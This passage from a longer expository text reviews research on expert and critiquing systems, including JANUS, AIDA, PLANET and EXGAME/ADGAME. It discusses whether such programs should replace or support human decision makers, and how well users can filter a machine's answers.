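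Changing a program's role can therefore be harder than it seems. A builder can show the same engine's answer before or after the doctor's, but good comments on the doctor's plan may require knowledge that the engine didn't need to produce its answer. Edwards and colleagues later found more generally that replacement and support roles need different knowledge bases. QMR was easier to convert because it could reuse its disease profiles, whereas ONCOCIN's rules were mostly about what to do next.

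Other builders tried to save the doctor from entering a plan at all. *Critiquing based on computer-stored medical records* (Van der Lei, 1991) describes HyperCritic, which commented on how Dutch general practitioners treated high blood pressure. HyperCritic took all its information from the records the practitioners already kept on a computer, so they did not have to answer a long series of questions like MYCIN's.

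The drawback was that HyperCritic could not query the doctor about their intentions. For example, a record might show a switch from one blood-pressure drug to another. A critic might reasonably suggest that the doctor could have raised the dose instead if the first drug was too weak, but the same comment would be foolish if that drug gave the patient a persistent cough. Van der Lei argues that reconstructing the doctor's intentions is central to a critique, and that a record may hold some evidence of them, such as a stated treatment goal. But doctors who remember why they changed a drug have little reason to write it down for a computer, and van der Lei also warns against using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for.

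### JANUS and the many acceptable kitchens

Gerhard Fischer and colleagues at the University of Colorado chose kitchen design for JANUS, a critiquing system of the late 1980s. A system that critiques cancer treatment can compare the doctor's plan with a protocol, but kitchen design has no equivalent document. Two designers can fit the same room with different and equally good kitchens, and the owners may discover what they want only when they see a drawing.

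In JANUS, a kitchen designer picks sinks, stoves, cupboards and other units from a palette and places them on a floor plan. Each critic is a rule about how the units should relate to one another, and JANUS comments when a change to the plan breaks a rule. One rule concerns the "work triangle" between the sink, the stove and the refrigerator, whose sides should add up to less than 23 feet so that the cook does not have to walk too far. Suppose the sides measure 6, 7 and 8 feet, a total of 21. If the designer moves the refrigerator to the far wall and the sides become 6, 10 and 9 feet, the total rises to 25, and JANUS displays a message but does not move the refrigerator back.

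The designer can also ask for the reasons behind a message. JANUS links its rules to a hypertext collection of design questions, with answers and arguments for and against each. A designer who has put a stove beside a door might find the argument that people coming through could knock over a hot pan. If the door leads only to a broom cupboard, the argument has little force and the designer can leave the stove there. JANUS gives its users grounds for deciding that a rule does not apply, whereas MYCIN's WHY command displayed the rule behind a question. A later version of JANUS let designers add new units and change the rules themselves.

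Fischer and Reeves (1992), in *Beyond Intelligent Interfaces*, explain why this group had turned away from classic expert systems such as MYCIN and R1. They reject the assumptions that users can state their whole problem in advance and that they are content to serve mainly as a source of data. Part of their evidence comes from conversations they recorded between customers and sales staff at a hardware store in Boulder, Colorado, that stocked more than 350,000 items. One customer wanted to attach a sign to a metal pole but did not know how, so could not name the right product. The customer and the assistant had to work out the problem and the solution together. One successful store is a small sample, though the researchers chose it as a model because of its strong reputation with customers.

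Hagglund summarises the group's argument that critics suit fields in which a complete expert system is either unrealistic or uninteresting. A complete system for kitchen design would be both, because a program cannot meet requirements that the owners have not yet thought of, and because people often enjoy designing their own kitchens. A program that could draw a hundred excellent kitchens would weaken the first reason but not the second. However, someone who finds kitchen design tedious might be glad to hand over the whole job.

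HYDRA, the group's later design for such systems, divides critics into three kinds. Generic critics apply to any kitchen. Specific critics depend on what the designer has stated about the particular kitchen, for example that the cook is left-handed or that the household has small children. Interpretative critics examine the design from a particular viewpoint, such as its resale value. A kitchen can satisfy one viewpoint and fail another, and the program does not have to decide which matters more. Hagglund sees this as a general strength of analytical critics. When experts disagree, as the two surgeons did, a critic can keep both approaches in its knowledge base and assess a plan against each.

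### When to interrupt

JANUS displayed its messages without being asked. The same group also built LISP-CRITIC, which suggested improvements to programs written in Lisp, but only when the programmer selected a piece of code and requested help. Another of the group's systems, ACTIVIST, monitored a person's use of a text editor, inferred what the person was trying to do and suggested a quicker way without being asked.

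A program that waits for a request keeps the user in control, but Fischer and Reeves point out that people can't ask about things they don't know exist. A writer who deletes a paragraph one letter at a time will never look up the command that deletes it at once. A program that volunteers advice reaches that writer but also bothers one who knows the command and has a reason to go slowly. Langlotz and Shortliffe raised the threshold for a comment, which works well if the program can judge what is significant. With a poor threshold, users either miss serious warnings or see so many trivial ones that they stop reading.

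Irandoust cites the view that people tolerate criticism more easily from a computer than from a colleague because it stays private. This seems plausible for a kitchen designer working alone, but it fits hospital systems less well, since ONCOCIN kept the doctors' changes for others to review.

A designer could also easily mistake a lack of messages for approval. A kitchen design that produces no messages has passed the rules in the program, but there may be no rule about whether a wheelchair can turn between the counters. Hagglund suggests that a critic with partial knowledge should show the user how reliable its comments are. This helps where the builders know which areas they have left out, but not where nobody has noticed the gap. Critics are brittle in this way, as are the expert systems they were meant to improve on.

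### A controlled test on blood antibodies

Philip Smith, Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues at Ohio State University studied how a critic affects its users' decisions in a field where answers can be right or wrong. Before a transfusion, hospital technologists must check whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. They mix the patient's serum with several samples of red cells with known surface markers, called antigens, and see which samples react.

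A small invented panel illustrates the reasoning. K, E and Fyᵃ are antigens, and a plus sign means that the cells carry the antigen.

| Cell sample | K | E | Fyᵃ | Reaction with the patient's serum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | − | + | Yes |
| 2 | − | + | − | No |
| 3 | + | + | − | Yes |
| 4 | − | − | + | No |

Sample 2 carries E and did not react, so the technologist rules out an antibody against E. Sample 4 rules out Fyᵃ in the same way. Only K is left, and it is present in both samples that reacted. Real panels have more samples and many more antigens, and a patient may have several antibodies at once, so mistakes are easy to make. For example, a technologist might cross off K because of sample 3, forgetting that only samples that did not react can rule anything out. A critic can catch this mistake as soon as the technologist marks the sheet, well before they have a finished answer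 to defend. Commenting on intermediate steps therefore partly answers the objection that critics arrive too late.

*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who used such a critic with a control group who had no decision support. Each group worked on four cases, and the technologists with the critic had a significantly lower rate of misdiagnosis across them (p < 0.000005).

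The experiment measured how well the user and the program performed together, which the published tests of MYCIN and QMR had not done. But its control group worked unaided, so the comparison cannot show whether a critic is better than a program that simply names the antibody. A related study, *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, investigates the errors technologists make and compares designs for systems meant to reduce them.

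Guerlain and colleagues also tested what happens when the critic's own knowledge is inadequate, by including material that AIDA handled badly. A weak antibody, for example, may fail to react with cells that carry its antigen, and the usual method then wrongly rules it out. A program that enforces the method would object to a technologist who rightly kept that antibody on the list. The technologist has done the analysis and has reasons to weigh against the objection, which someone who receives a finished answer may not have. But a confident objection can still talk a person out of a correct conclusion. The pooled result for the four cases cannot separate these effects, because a critic that prevented many routine slips could lower the overall error rate while misleading some technologists on the case it handled worst.

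## PLANET and expert support systems: advice on planning with no agreed answer

The technologists who used AIDA were identifying antibodies in a patient's blood, so their answers were either right or wrong. In the early 1980s, planning managers at a large computer manufacturer wanted help with plans that nobody could check in this way. They considered their existing computer tools inadequate and wanted a "planner's assistant" that would take an active part in planning. Vasant Dhar worked with them to develop PLANET, which he described in his 1984 doctoral thesis at the University of Pittsburgh. Harry Pople, who had started INTERNIST-1 with Jack Myers, wrote two papers about PLANET with Dhar.

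A new computer takes several years to go from first plans to steady production. Dhar and Pople explain in *PLANET* that planners had to decide early which parts to make or buy, where to make them, and how to test them. From these decisions, the planners calculated how much capital, labour and space the company would need. Ordinary modelling software did this calculation well but gave little help when a decision changed, because it stored the equations but not the reasons for the decisions. A manager then had to remember why colleagues had made each choice and which others depended on it.

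### Why the planners' rules did not work

Dhar and Pople first tried to build a conventional expert system. In *Rule-Based Versus Structure-Based Models for Explaining and Generating Expert Behavior* (1987), they report that they collected rules from experienced planners and ran several prototypes on real cases, but the results did not match the planners' own reasoning.

One of their sample rules concludes, with a certainty of 0.8, that a plant needs more labour if more material passes through it. A planner pressed for such a rule would add conditions that the figure of 0.8 does not show. The plant might not need more labour if the company changed its work rules, laid out the plant more efficiently or sent some production elsewhere.

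The paper's sample data show how much the conditions matter. One stage of testing receives 110 modules, the assemblies of chips that go into the computer. It uses a tester called the FC-333, which needs 3 units of direct labour per module, or 330 in all. If the volume doubles and the tester stays the same, the stage needs 660 units. Switching to another tester, the QV, would reduce that to about 440, because the QV needs only about 2 units per module. However, the QV requires $50,000 of capital, compared with $25,000 for the FC-333. If the company sent the work to another plant, the stage would need no labour.

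This also explained some apparent disagreement among the experts. Different planners, and sometimes the same planner on different days, gave different rules for what looked like the same situation. Dhar and Pople found that the rules often rested on different assumptions about the factory. Unlike the two surgeons' dispute over values, such a disagreement may disappear once everyone states their assumptions.

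The builders found that adding every exception to the rules, much as Digital did with XCON, produced too many rules to keep up to date. They decided instead to represent the factory itself, with its activities and the materials flowing between them, and to let the user change the parts.

### Three features of planning problems

Dhar (1985), in *On the Plausibility and Scope of Expert Systems in Management*, compares planning with fields where knowledge-based programs had already done well. In physics, answers can be checked against theory. Medicine has less theory of this kind, but some doctors consistently do well on hard cases, so someone building a program knows whom to interview. Long-range planning in a large organisation has no stable theory and no planners recognised as exceptionally skilled.

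Dhar attributes the difficulty partly to the assumptions behind any planning model. The known constraints rule out some combinations of products, processes and equipment but leave many possible. Planners have to choose among these, often tentatively, and each forecast of labour or capital holds only for the combination they chose.

The expertise is also spread over several people, as is the responsibility. One department may know the testing methods and another the space available, while senior managers set policies that limit both. Interviewing the best planner for longer would therefore not collect all the knowledge.

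Finally, the model keeps changing. A doctor could enter a case into MYCIN, get a recommendation and end the consultation, but a company makes each planning decision in a setting that its earlier decisions created. New information may fit the existing plan, or it may force the planners to rebuild much of it.

Dhar does not claim that all management problems lack an agreed answer. The paper lists programs for loan assessment, portfolio management and welfare eligibility that were meant to capture the skill of one person. An expert system may suit those decisions reasonably well, even though managers or officials make them.

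None of the three features implies that a plan lacks a single correct answer. If everyone at the company agreed to aim for the lowest cost, the assumptions would still be uncertain, scattered and liable to change. Dhar's analysis therefore explains well why a builder can never finish the knowledge base, but showing that a person should make the choices requires a further argument.

### One withdrawn assumption

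PLANET's knowledge base holds the options known to the company's planners, arranged in levels. A function such as module testing can have several configurations, or arrangements of activities, and each activity can use several methods, such as different testers. The program divides this knowledge among data structures that represent departments or individual specialists. When a choice changes in one area, the program sends a message to the areas that the change may affect, and each adjusts its part of the plan.

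Some choices follow from constraints. For example, if the repair area diagnoses faults in detail, a rule stops the testing area from doing the same expensive work. These rules refer to general properties, such as the level of diagnosis, rather than particular products, so the company can add a new tester without rewriting them. The rules mostly eliminate options. Dhar and Pople had noticed that managers often found it easier to say what was unacceptable than to name the best choice.

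When the constraints no longer narrow the options, the program compares those that remain and picks one, or the user does. The program records the reason for every choice, including which earlier choices it depended on.

In the published session, the existing plan relied on detailed diagnosis in the repair area, where a special tester would trace each fault to within three chips. The testing area therefore only identified the faulty board, which was quicker and let it handle high volumes. The user then withdrew the assumption of three-chip diagnosis and required the repair area to use the QV tester for board-level diagnosis. Without this requirement, PLANET might have removed diagnosis from the repair area.

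The program listed four affected areas: module testing, module repair, and two later stages that tested larger parts of the machine. It then rebuilt those parts of the plan. The main choices came from both sides:

| Choice | Made by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No three-chip diagnosis in repair | User | The old assumption no longer held |
| Board-level diagnosis in repair | User | A requirement for the new plan |
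| A functional test in repair | PLANET | No other activity there could provide this diagnosis |
| Combined functional and speed test in the testing area | PLANET | It compared better on resources than separate tests |
| The L-200 tester for the combined test | PLANET | It followed from the choices already made |
| Three-chip diagnosis with the L-200 | User | The user selected it from two options |
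| Combined testing and repair of assembly faults | PLANET | Less unfinished work and higher throughput, but more capital |
| Destination of modules with assembly faults | User | The knowledge base lacked this information |

Along with the change of tester, detailed diagnosis moved from repair to testing, and high-volume work moved from testing to repair. Modelling software could have recalculated the labour needed for a new volume under the old arrangement, but someone would have had to notice that the arrangement no longer made sense.

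The user could ask for the reasons behind any choice. For the combined testing and repair of assembly faults, the program displayed the advantages and disadvantages in the table, the options it had eliminated, and why it had eliminated them. For the board-level diagnosis in repair, it displayed "YOU told me so." These explanations were particularly useful in planning because a manager who knew the repair area well might know little about testing, and could learn from the program why a testing choice had affected repair.

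Dhar gives a shorter example that shows why the program keeps rejected options. If the company chooses circuit boards that carry signals through their interior, PLANET rules out test processes designed for boards that carry signals only on the surface. If the company later abandons the interior boards, the program brings those processes back into consideration, along with any new ones. Dhar and Pople complain that companies usually lost this information because the reasons for rejecting an option ended up in filing cabinets or long reports.

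### What PLANET left to the manager

Dhar calls PLANET a "reactive support tool" because the manager had to notice that an assumption had failed and enter the change. The manager or the planning staff also had to supply the alternatives. PLANET could combine known testers and configurations in new ways, but it could not generate a tester or configuration that nobody had described. If the shop owners in the earlier example had used a similar program to choose a new market, it could have traced the effects of opening a branch abroad, but it would have included a partnership only if someone had entered that option.

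Judging by the technology of 1985, Dhar thought computers would probably be unable to help invent options in the near future. Today's language models can suggest partnerships and many other options. Their suggestions may remove one reason for involving the manager, but they do not settle which option the company should prefer.

PLANET compared options on measures such as capital, throughput, space and labour. The available space was a limit, labour was supposed to be close to a target, and less capital was better. The program then chose the option that was most "balanced" across the measures, but somebody had to decide that balance was the right aim. A company short of cash might prefer the cheapest option even if it was slow and needed more staff than planned.

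The user could overrule this choice with a command called PURSUE, and used it to select three-chip diagnosis with the L-200 without waiting for the program's preference. But Dhar and Pople also allowed for a session in which the program took the initiative with little guidance. A manager who accepted every choice in such a session would have given PLANET something close to a replacement role, even though the program and the planning problem were the same.

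PLANET was still a prototype when Dhar and Pople described it. It covered only a limited part of the manufacturing process, and they estimated that a full version would take another one or two person-years of work, mostly by the company's own staff. The session is a simplified demonstration. It is good evidence that the program could trace the effects of a changed assumption, but it does not show whether managers made better plans with it.

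### Expert support systems in use

PLANET fits the term "expert support system", which Luconi and colleagues were proposing at about the same time. They wrote the first version of their paper in December 1984 and published another in the *Sloan Management Review* in autumn 1986. In the subtitle, they called these systems "the next challenge for management", and PLANET helps to explain the challenge. A company could not simply buy the expertise, because much of it was held in the company's own departments and would change with its plans.

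KEMA, the shared laboratory of the Dutch electricity utilities, put expert support systems into practice. *MEDESS*, an account of the design method used there in four cases, reports that one system helped two consultants do twice as much work and do it more accurately. Two users is a very small sample, and both were already experts, so they could probably recognise poor advice. But the result concerns how well the consultants worked with the system, so it is more relevant to the case for support than a test of a program's answers alone. The method also required designers to give as much attention to understanding a problem as to solving it.

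Göran Forslund of Linköping University reached a similar view after providing expert-system support to a manufacturer of biotechnical equipment. In *Toward cooperative advice-giving systems*, Forslund (1995) draws on this experience to argue for a shift from systems that solve problems to systems that give advice. He treats the person and the program as a joint cognitive system, so designers consider how the two work together instead of improving the program alone. Forslund thinks this approach works especially well in creative tasks such as design, which have no single correct solution. Experience with one manufacturer can show that the approach is practical there, but it is weak evidence about design in general.

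*Opinion-Based Systems*, a thesis on the same kind of advice, uses several commercial case studies from a ten-year period. It attributes many of the troubles of expert systems, including users' refusal to accept them, to a mismatch between the tasks builders designed the programs for and the situations in which people used them. This adds a possible cause to Gill's list of managerial problems. A company could keep its developers and maintain its rules, yet still have a program that solved problems alone when its staff wanted help with part of a decision.

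The thesis proposes a design for cooperative systems and tests it in a medium-sized program called CONSIDER. The design must be flexible and easier to maintain as well as cooperative. Some of the benefits of a system like CONSIDER could therefore come from better engineering, and an expert system that gives a single answer might share them.

### The argument for the user's participation

These projects support a common argument for cooperative advice, which has five steps:

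1. Some decisions have no agreed criterion for ranking the options.
2. A program that returns one answer has to rank the options somehow, so it must use a criterion that its builder or someone else has chosen.
3. The people responsible for the decision should choose the criterion.
4. They cannot state it completely in advance, because they learn what matters to them by looking at the options, and because circumstances change.
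5. They therefore need to take part while the program works out the options.

The second step applies even to a program that displays several options instead of ranking them, because a useful list has to leave something out. PLANET displayed several options at some points, and QMR's lists of possible diagnoses are similar. A program that shows the shop owners five markets has already applied a criterion to exclude the rest, and the owners may never learn what it was.

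The third step is a claim about responsibility and does not imply that the responsible people will choose well. A company's owners might get higher profits from a program with a sensible fixed aim than from a manager who changes priorities every month, but they could still reasonably want a manager to answer for the plan. The step also leaves open who counts as responsible. PLANET represents workers as a quantity of labour, although moving testing to another plant affects them at least as much as it does the planning manager.

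The argument depends most on the fourth step, because people who could state their aims completely could leave the rest to the program. The PLANET session offers slight support for this step. The user did not list three-chip diagnosis with the L-200 as a requirement at the start, and chose it only when the program reached that point. But the user may have known all along and waited to enter it. Experiments that recorded people's stated aims before and after they saw the options would provide better evidence.

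Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, gave the best-known reasons for accepting the step in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called problems such as urban poverty "wicked" because planners cannot define them completely before trying to solve them. Someone who thinks that poverty comes from a lack of jobs will collect different facts from someone who blames poor schools, and each explanation suggests a different remedy. Planners also have no clear test for when a wicked problem is solved, and they can judge solutions only as better or worse, not as true or false. They cannot experiment freely, because a city that builds a motorway in the wrong place cannot easily undo the damage.

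On this account, people have to argue about what the problem is, not just choose between options a program has found, and their view of the problem develops along with their ideas for solving it. This supports participation but exposes a weakness in PLANET, which starts from a description of the factory and its known alternatives. Managers could use it to find another way to test a computer, but not to consider whether they were planning the wrong computer. Rittel and Webber also wanted the people affected to take part in the argument, and a single manager at a terminal cannot represent them all.

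The manufacturer's problem was tamer than urban poverty in some ways. Senior managers had the authority to settle a dispute about the company's aims, whereas no one has that authority in a city divided over a motorway. The planners could also test many assumptions in PLANET before the company spent any money. The account of wicked problems therefore applies more strongly to the early question of what to make than to the later choice of testers.

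Simon's paper on ill-structured problems, published the same year, provides the strongest objection to the whole argument. If a program can break a vague task into well-structured parts, as Simon's architect did, the task's initial lack of structure does not prove that a person must help with it later.

PLANET supports Simon on this point. Dhar and Pople cite the paper on architects as a general description of the modelling they had in mind. In the session, each open choice created constraints that settled others. The program could have finished the plan without the user by using its own comparison at every open choice, even though nobody could have written down a full procedure for the problem at the start.

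But the program could finish only because its builders had given it a way to choose when the constraints did not settle the choice. Simon's architect similarly supplies goals that the client left open. A client who dislikes the first drawings can ask for changes, which is also participation, though it comes late. Simon's objection therefore refutes the claim that unstructured decisions need a person because no procedure can deal with them, but it does not refute the claim that a person should decide what the procedure is for.

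His account also suggests a practical division of work, in which the program works out the consequences of each choice and stops for the user to choose when the constraints leave several options. This is harder in a large plan, which can contain thousands of choices, more than any manager could consider. PLANET worked through the open choices in an order meant to reflect how important the user thought each area was. The order affects the plan as well as the manager's time, because early choices constrain later ones and may leave only one option for an area near the end.

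## Replacing or supporting the decision maker: tests of the two roles

PLANET's user could make each open choice or leave it to the program, but nobody measured which produced better plans. Edwards, Duan and Robins (2000) came closer to such a comparison in *An analysis of expert systems for business decision making*. They studied two expert systems for the same business, one in a replacement role and one in a support role, and reviewed evidence from many years of commercial use.

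### One simulated company, two programs

The business was a simulated manufacturing company in a competitive game that students normally play. *The use of expert systems for decision making in organizations* (Duan, 1993), a thesis supervised by Edwards and Robins, explains that the game allowed more control over the experiments than a real organisation would. One program, EXGAME, ran the company with little human help. Its structure followed Anthony's three levels of management, which Gorry and Morton had also used. Duan then built a second program, ADGAME, based on EXGAME, to advise human players.

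The two roles needed different tests. EXGAME played several times against human rivals, and its success was measured by its own results in the game. ADGAME's success was measured by how well its users played and by their opinions of it as an aid.

*Experiences with EXGAME* (1998) reports that EXGAME could replace human players in operational decisions and outperformed them, but that replacing their strategic input was impractical. In a manufacturing company, an operational decision might be how much material to order for next month, which follows largely from demand and cost. A strategic decision might be whether to compete on price or on quality, and the result depends on what rivals do. Edwards and colleagues concluded that replacement works for operational decisions and for tactical ones, Anthony's middle level, but has limitations at the strategic level.

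The game had no real expert whose knowledge the builders could collect, so they developed EXGAME partly by experimenting. A builder can test an ordering rule many times within one game, but needs a whole game to test a strategy. EXGAME may therefore have failed at strategy partly because it lacked knowledge that a program could in principle have used. If so, its failure is weaker evidence that strategy needs a person.

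ADGAME could improve its users' decisions, but its knowledge base had to differ from EXGAME's in places. One likely reason is that EXGAME mostly had to deal with the results of its own earlier decisions, while an adviser must also help a player who has already overspent on machinery or let stock run out. ONCOCIN's builders had faced a similar difficulty when they turned a consultant into a critic.

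The players' reactions were less encouraging. *An analysis of users' reactions to an expert advisory system* (Duan, Edwards and Robins, 1995) describes two experiments with ADGAME. Players showed considerable reluctance to use it when it was optional, especially the "worst" potential users. They also doubted that it would help them learn or make them more confident in their decisions. The only benefit they expected was saving time, but ADGAME didn't save them any. EXGAME did make decision-making more efficient.

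The times differ because a program in a replacement role removes a task, whereas an advisory program adds the task of reading and judging its advice. An advisory program can still be worth the extra time if decisions improve enough, but it will probably not save a company labour.

The reluctance is a more serious problem for the support role, because an adviser can improve decisions only if people use it. If the weakest players avoid it, those who could gain the most don't benefit. The reluctance also makes optional advice hard to evaluate. If players who choose to consult an adviser score 10% higher than those who don't, some or all of the difference could be because they were already better players.

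Barton, Rajkumar and Randolph (1990), in *Use and Effectiveness of an Analogy-Based Expert System*, obtained a more favourable result with a simpler kind of help. Their program retrieved earlier decisions and their results for players of a business simulation, and the players who used it scored better on the game's grading criterion. They used it most at the start and little or not at all near the end. Barton and colleagues infer that it helped more with early strategic choices than with later operating ones. That would fit the idea that strategic decisions call for support, but another possible explanation is that players needed other people's results less by the end because they had their own to learn from.

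Two of the original researchers returned to the experiment in *Artificial intelligence for decision making in the era of Big Data* (Duan, Edwards and Dwivedi, 2019). They interpret the findings in Simon's terms to mean that expert systems can replace people in structured and semi-structured decisions, but are better used to support them in unstructured decisions at the strategic level. They also review how recommendation programs changed over several decades. Early ones advised on major investments such as property or shares and were little used in practice. Later ones handle large numbers of small decisions, such as which film to watch, and are central to companies like Netflix and Amazon.

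The consequences of a mistake also affect which role people will accept. Taste in films has no single correct answer, so programs that recommend films are advisory systems by Beemer and Gregg's definition. Yet many viewers let the program choose the next film, because a bad choice wastes only an evening.

### The user as data gatherer and filter

ADGAME and MYCIN both left the decision with the user. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods, then a researcher at Westinghouse, argued that leaving someone the final decision doesn't amount to supporting them. He imagined a computer consultant whose designers had concentrated on making its answers usually correct. The user starts the session, the machine controls data collection and offers a solution, and the user may ask for an explanation before accepting or overriding the solution. Woods let readers judge how far real systems fitted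 this description, but a session with MYCIN followed almost the same steps.

Such a user gathers the data that the machine cannot collect itself, such as the findings of a patient examination or a voltage reading, and filters out the machine's bad answers. The designers left these two jobs to the user because they had automated the rest, not because people do them well.

Woods thought this arrangement put users in a "double-bind" between responsibility and authority. A doctor remains responsible for the patient and is formally free to override the machine. But if the doctor overrides it and the patient dies, the hospital will have a record showing that the computer was right and the doctor ignored it. If the consequences of a mistaken override are serious enough, the doctor may accept every answer without evaluating it. Another doctor might reject every answer, also without evaluating it,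 and look for reasons to call the machine unreliable.

People usually avoid this bind when they refer a problem to a human specialist, because they hand over both authority and responsibility, and the specialist becomes the main problem solver. The imagined computer does the specialist's work, but the person who asked for help remains responsible.

Designers often treated users' reluctance as a separate problem that added conveniences could solve. Woods cites a proposal to let doctors report facts they thought important even if the program did not use them. In his view, poor acceptance very often resulted from how the designers had divided the work between user and program. The survey by Teach and Shortliffe gives this view some support, since doctors preferred programs that helped with their work to programs that took it over. But a support role does not guarantee acceptance. ADGAME's designers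 set out to help players make their own decisions, and many players still avoided it.

The filtering job also requires skill, and someone who no longer diagnoses faults gets little practice and may lose the ability to notice a wrong diagnosis. Commercial pressure could make this worse. Woods had seen developers resist giving explanations because displaying the rules might help a competitor copy the system. Others feared that good explanations would train employees well enough to leave and compete with the company.

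Even a user who spots a bad answer may have trouble repairing it. Woods quotes an account of a program that lays out integrated circuits and sometimes leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer who has to finish the job doesn't know why the program placed everything else as it did, and so has to rethink the whole layout.

### How much a filter adds

An invented example shows how hard it is for a person to improve on a fairly good machine by filtering its answers. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases. Users reject 15% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, and replace each rejected answer with their own, which is right half the time.

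Of the 80 right answers, users accept 68 and reject 12. Their replacements are right in 6 of those 12 cases. Of the 20 wrong answers, they reject 14 and replace 7 of them with right ones. The total is

68 + 6 + 7 = 81

The users have corrected 7 of the system's wrong answers and changed 6 of its right answers to wrong ones, so their review has raised accuracy by only one percentage point. If they catch only 40% of the wrong answers, they reject 8 and correct 4 of them. The total number of right answers is then 68 + 6 + 4 = 78, which is lower than for the system alone.

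To generalise, let p be the system's accuracy, f the share of right answers that users reject, c the share of wrong answers they catch, and r the accuracy of their replacements. Filtering helps only if the rescued cases outnumber the spoiled ones:

(1 − p) × c × r > p × f × (1 − r)

With the figures above, users must catch more than 60% of the wrong answers to improve on the system's accuracy. This threshold rises as the system improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to catch and more right ones to overturn. If the system is right 90% of the time and users behave as they did at first, they correct 3.5 cases in 100 but turn 6.75 right answers into wrong ones, so joint accuracy falls to 86.75%. Even if they caught every wrong answer, they would correct only 5 cases, and joint accuracy would stay below 90%.

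Woods suggests analysing filtering with signal detection theory, which measures how well a person can tell right answers from wrong ones separately from how much evidence the person needs before rejecting an answer. A count of rejections combines the two. Under the theory's standard bell-curve assumptions, the first three users in this table are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones and differ only in how readily they reject answers. The fourth is worse at telling the difference.

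| User | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Joint accuracy with an 80% system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 5% | 47% | 82.7% |
| Original example | 15% | 70% | 81% |
| Suspicious | 30% | 85% | 76.5% |
| Poor at telling right from wrong | 15% | 40% | 78% |

The suspicious user catches the most errors but has the lowest joint accuracy. Telling staff to check the computer's answers more carefully could therefore make results worse if they reject more answers without getting better at judging them. However, the table counts all mistakes equally. If accepting a wrong answer could kill a patient and rejecting a right one only leads to another blood test, the suspicious user may have the best policy.

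The example also assumes that users' replacements are equally good in every case. Cases the system gets wrong may be difficult for people too. If the original users could correct only 30% of the wrong answers they rejected, joint accuracy would be 78.2%. If they had information the system lacked and could correct 80% of those answers, it would be 85.2%.

Karsenty and Brezillon (1995), in *Cooperative problem solving and explanation*, mention a case from the French power system. Two pieces of equipment that are identical in theory may behave differently because of small differences in their construction or adjustment. A program based only on the theory may report a fault, while the operator in charge often knows why the two behave differently.

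Woods makes a related distinction between redundant and diverse designs. In a redundant design, the user solves the whole problem again and compares answers, which can protect against lapses of memory or attention. In a diverse design, the person and the machine contribute different knowledge, so one can succeed where the other would fail.

### When the machine's answer changes the user's

The calculation treats the user's judgment as independent of the system's answer, but seeing an answer can affect how people think about a problem. A common response to brittleness is to keep a person "in the loop" to apply expertise when the system meets a situation its designers did not foresee. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, call this person a "safety valve". This works only if the person can still assess the situation clearly after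 reading the system's suggestion.

The same researchers had tested the idea in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994). Airline pilots used versions of a program for rerouting flights in progress, for example to avoid a storm. The versions differed in how much of the planning the computer did, and the design strongly influenced which alternatives the pilots explored and what they decided. So two companies could both claim to have a pilot in the loop but get quite different amounts of protection from it.

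Woods had raised this possibility nine years earlier. People who supervise complicated equipment are known to settle on an explanation too soon and stop considering others. A machine that offers its own solution might broaden their search or narrow it further. He therefore wanted designers to find out where people's decisions went wrong before choosing a remedy. If operators overlook data, a better display may help more than a second diagnosis from the machine.

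### Technicians and a fault-finding program

In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults in an electromechanical device. The program directed them to make observations and take measurements, much as Woods's imaginary consultant would have.

Even gathering data turned out to need judgment. Karsenty and Brezillon, drawing on a later account by Woods and his colleagues, report that technicians described the symptoms of the same fault differently. When a description was not what the device expert who built the knowledge base would have expected, the program followed the wrong line of reasoning. For example, one technician might enter "no output" for a motor that another would describe as turning too slowly, and a rule that matches the first description won't match the second.

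A technician who only carries out the program's instructions has no way to notice a wrong entry, but one who has an idea of what is wrong with the device may see that the program's next question makes no sense and go back to correct the entry. Roth and colleagues concluded that the passive role was inadequate, because the technicians had to take an active part for the diagnosis to succeed.

*Active Participation in Highly Automated Systems*, a study of crews who supervise automated equipment, found a similar benefit. Active participants were better than passive ones at monitoring the system and diagnosing failures. They were also less bored while monitoring and less stressed while diagnosing. Talking to one another tended to help the active participants but made the passive ones perform worse.

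*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) later reduced the requirements for such participation to two. Users need to be able to see what the machine is doing and what it will do next, and to redirect it easily when they recognise a problem. INTERNIST-1 largely failed on redirection, and the circuit-layout program failed on both.

### What good human advisers do

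Woods also looked for evidence in how people advise one another. James Alty and Michael Coombs had studied the advisory services that helped university staff and students use computers in the late 1970s. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser kept control, asking for particular facts, thinking the matter over and offering a solution with little indication of how they had reached it. This closely resembles a consultation with a classic expert system.

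These advisers usually solved a problem, but often only the most immediate part of the user's real one. For example, a researcher might ask how to print a 2,000-page file. The print command would be a correct answer, but if the researcher wants the printout only to look for one wrong number, a better adviser would explain how to search the file. An adviser who asks only for the facts needed to answer the question never learns why the researcher wants the printout. In Gorry and Morton's terms, the advice covered the choice phase and skipped intelligence, the phase of working out what the problem is.

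In the more successful meetings, an experienced computer user with a job to do consulted a specialist in the local system. They shared control and worked out together which facts mattered. Each also stepped outside their own field to understand the problem better. It is hard to say how much of the success came from shared control, because these users also knew more to begin with. A complete beginner might not have been able to share control even with a willing adviser.

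Karsenty and Brezillon cite another study in which less experienced designers of computer networks talked with an expert. The designers proposed parts of a solution for the expert to assess, and very rarely asked the expert for one. When the assessment was negative, the expert always gave a reason and often suggested alternatives. Critiquing systems work in much the same way, so the finding supports that design for users who already have some competence.

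Drawing on such studies, Woods describes a good adviser as someone who can answer questions such as what an action would do, what side effects it would have, and how to prevent a particular outcome. PLANET could answer some such questions about a factory. Karsenty and Brezillon object only to systems that do nothing but produce solutions. They add that a helpful system may still need to produce them, since solutions are one of the things competent users want.

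### When people should leave the answer alone

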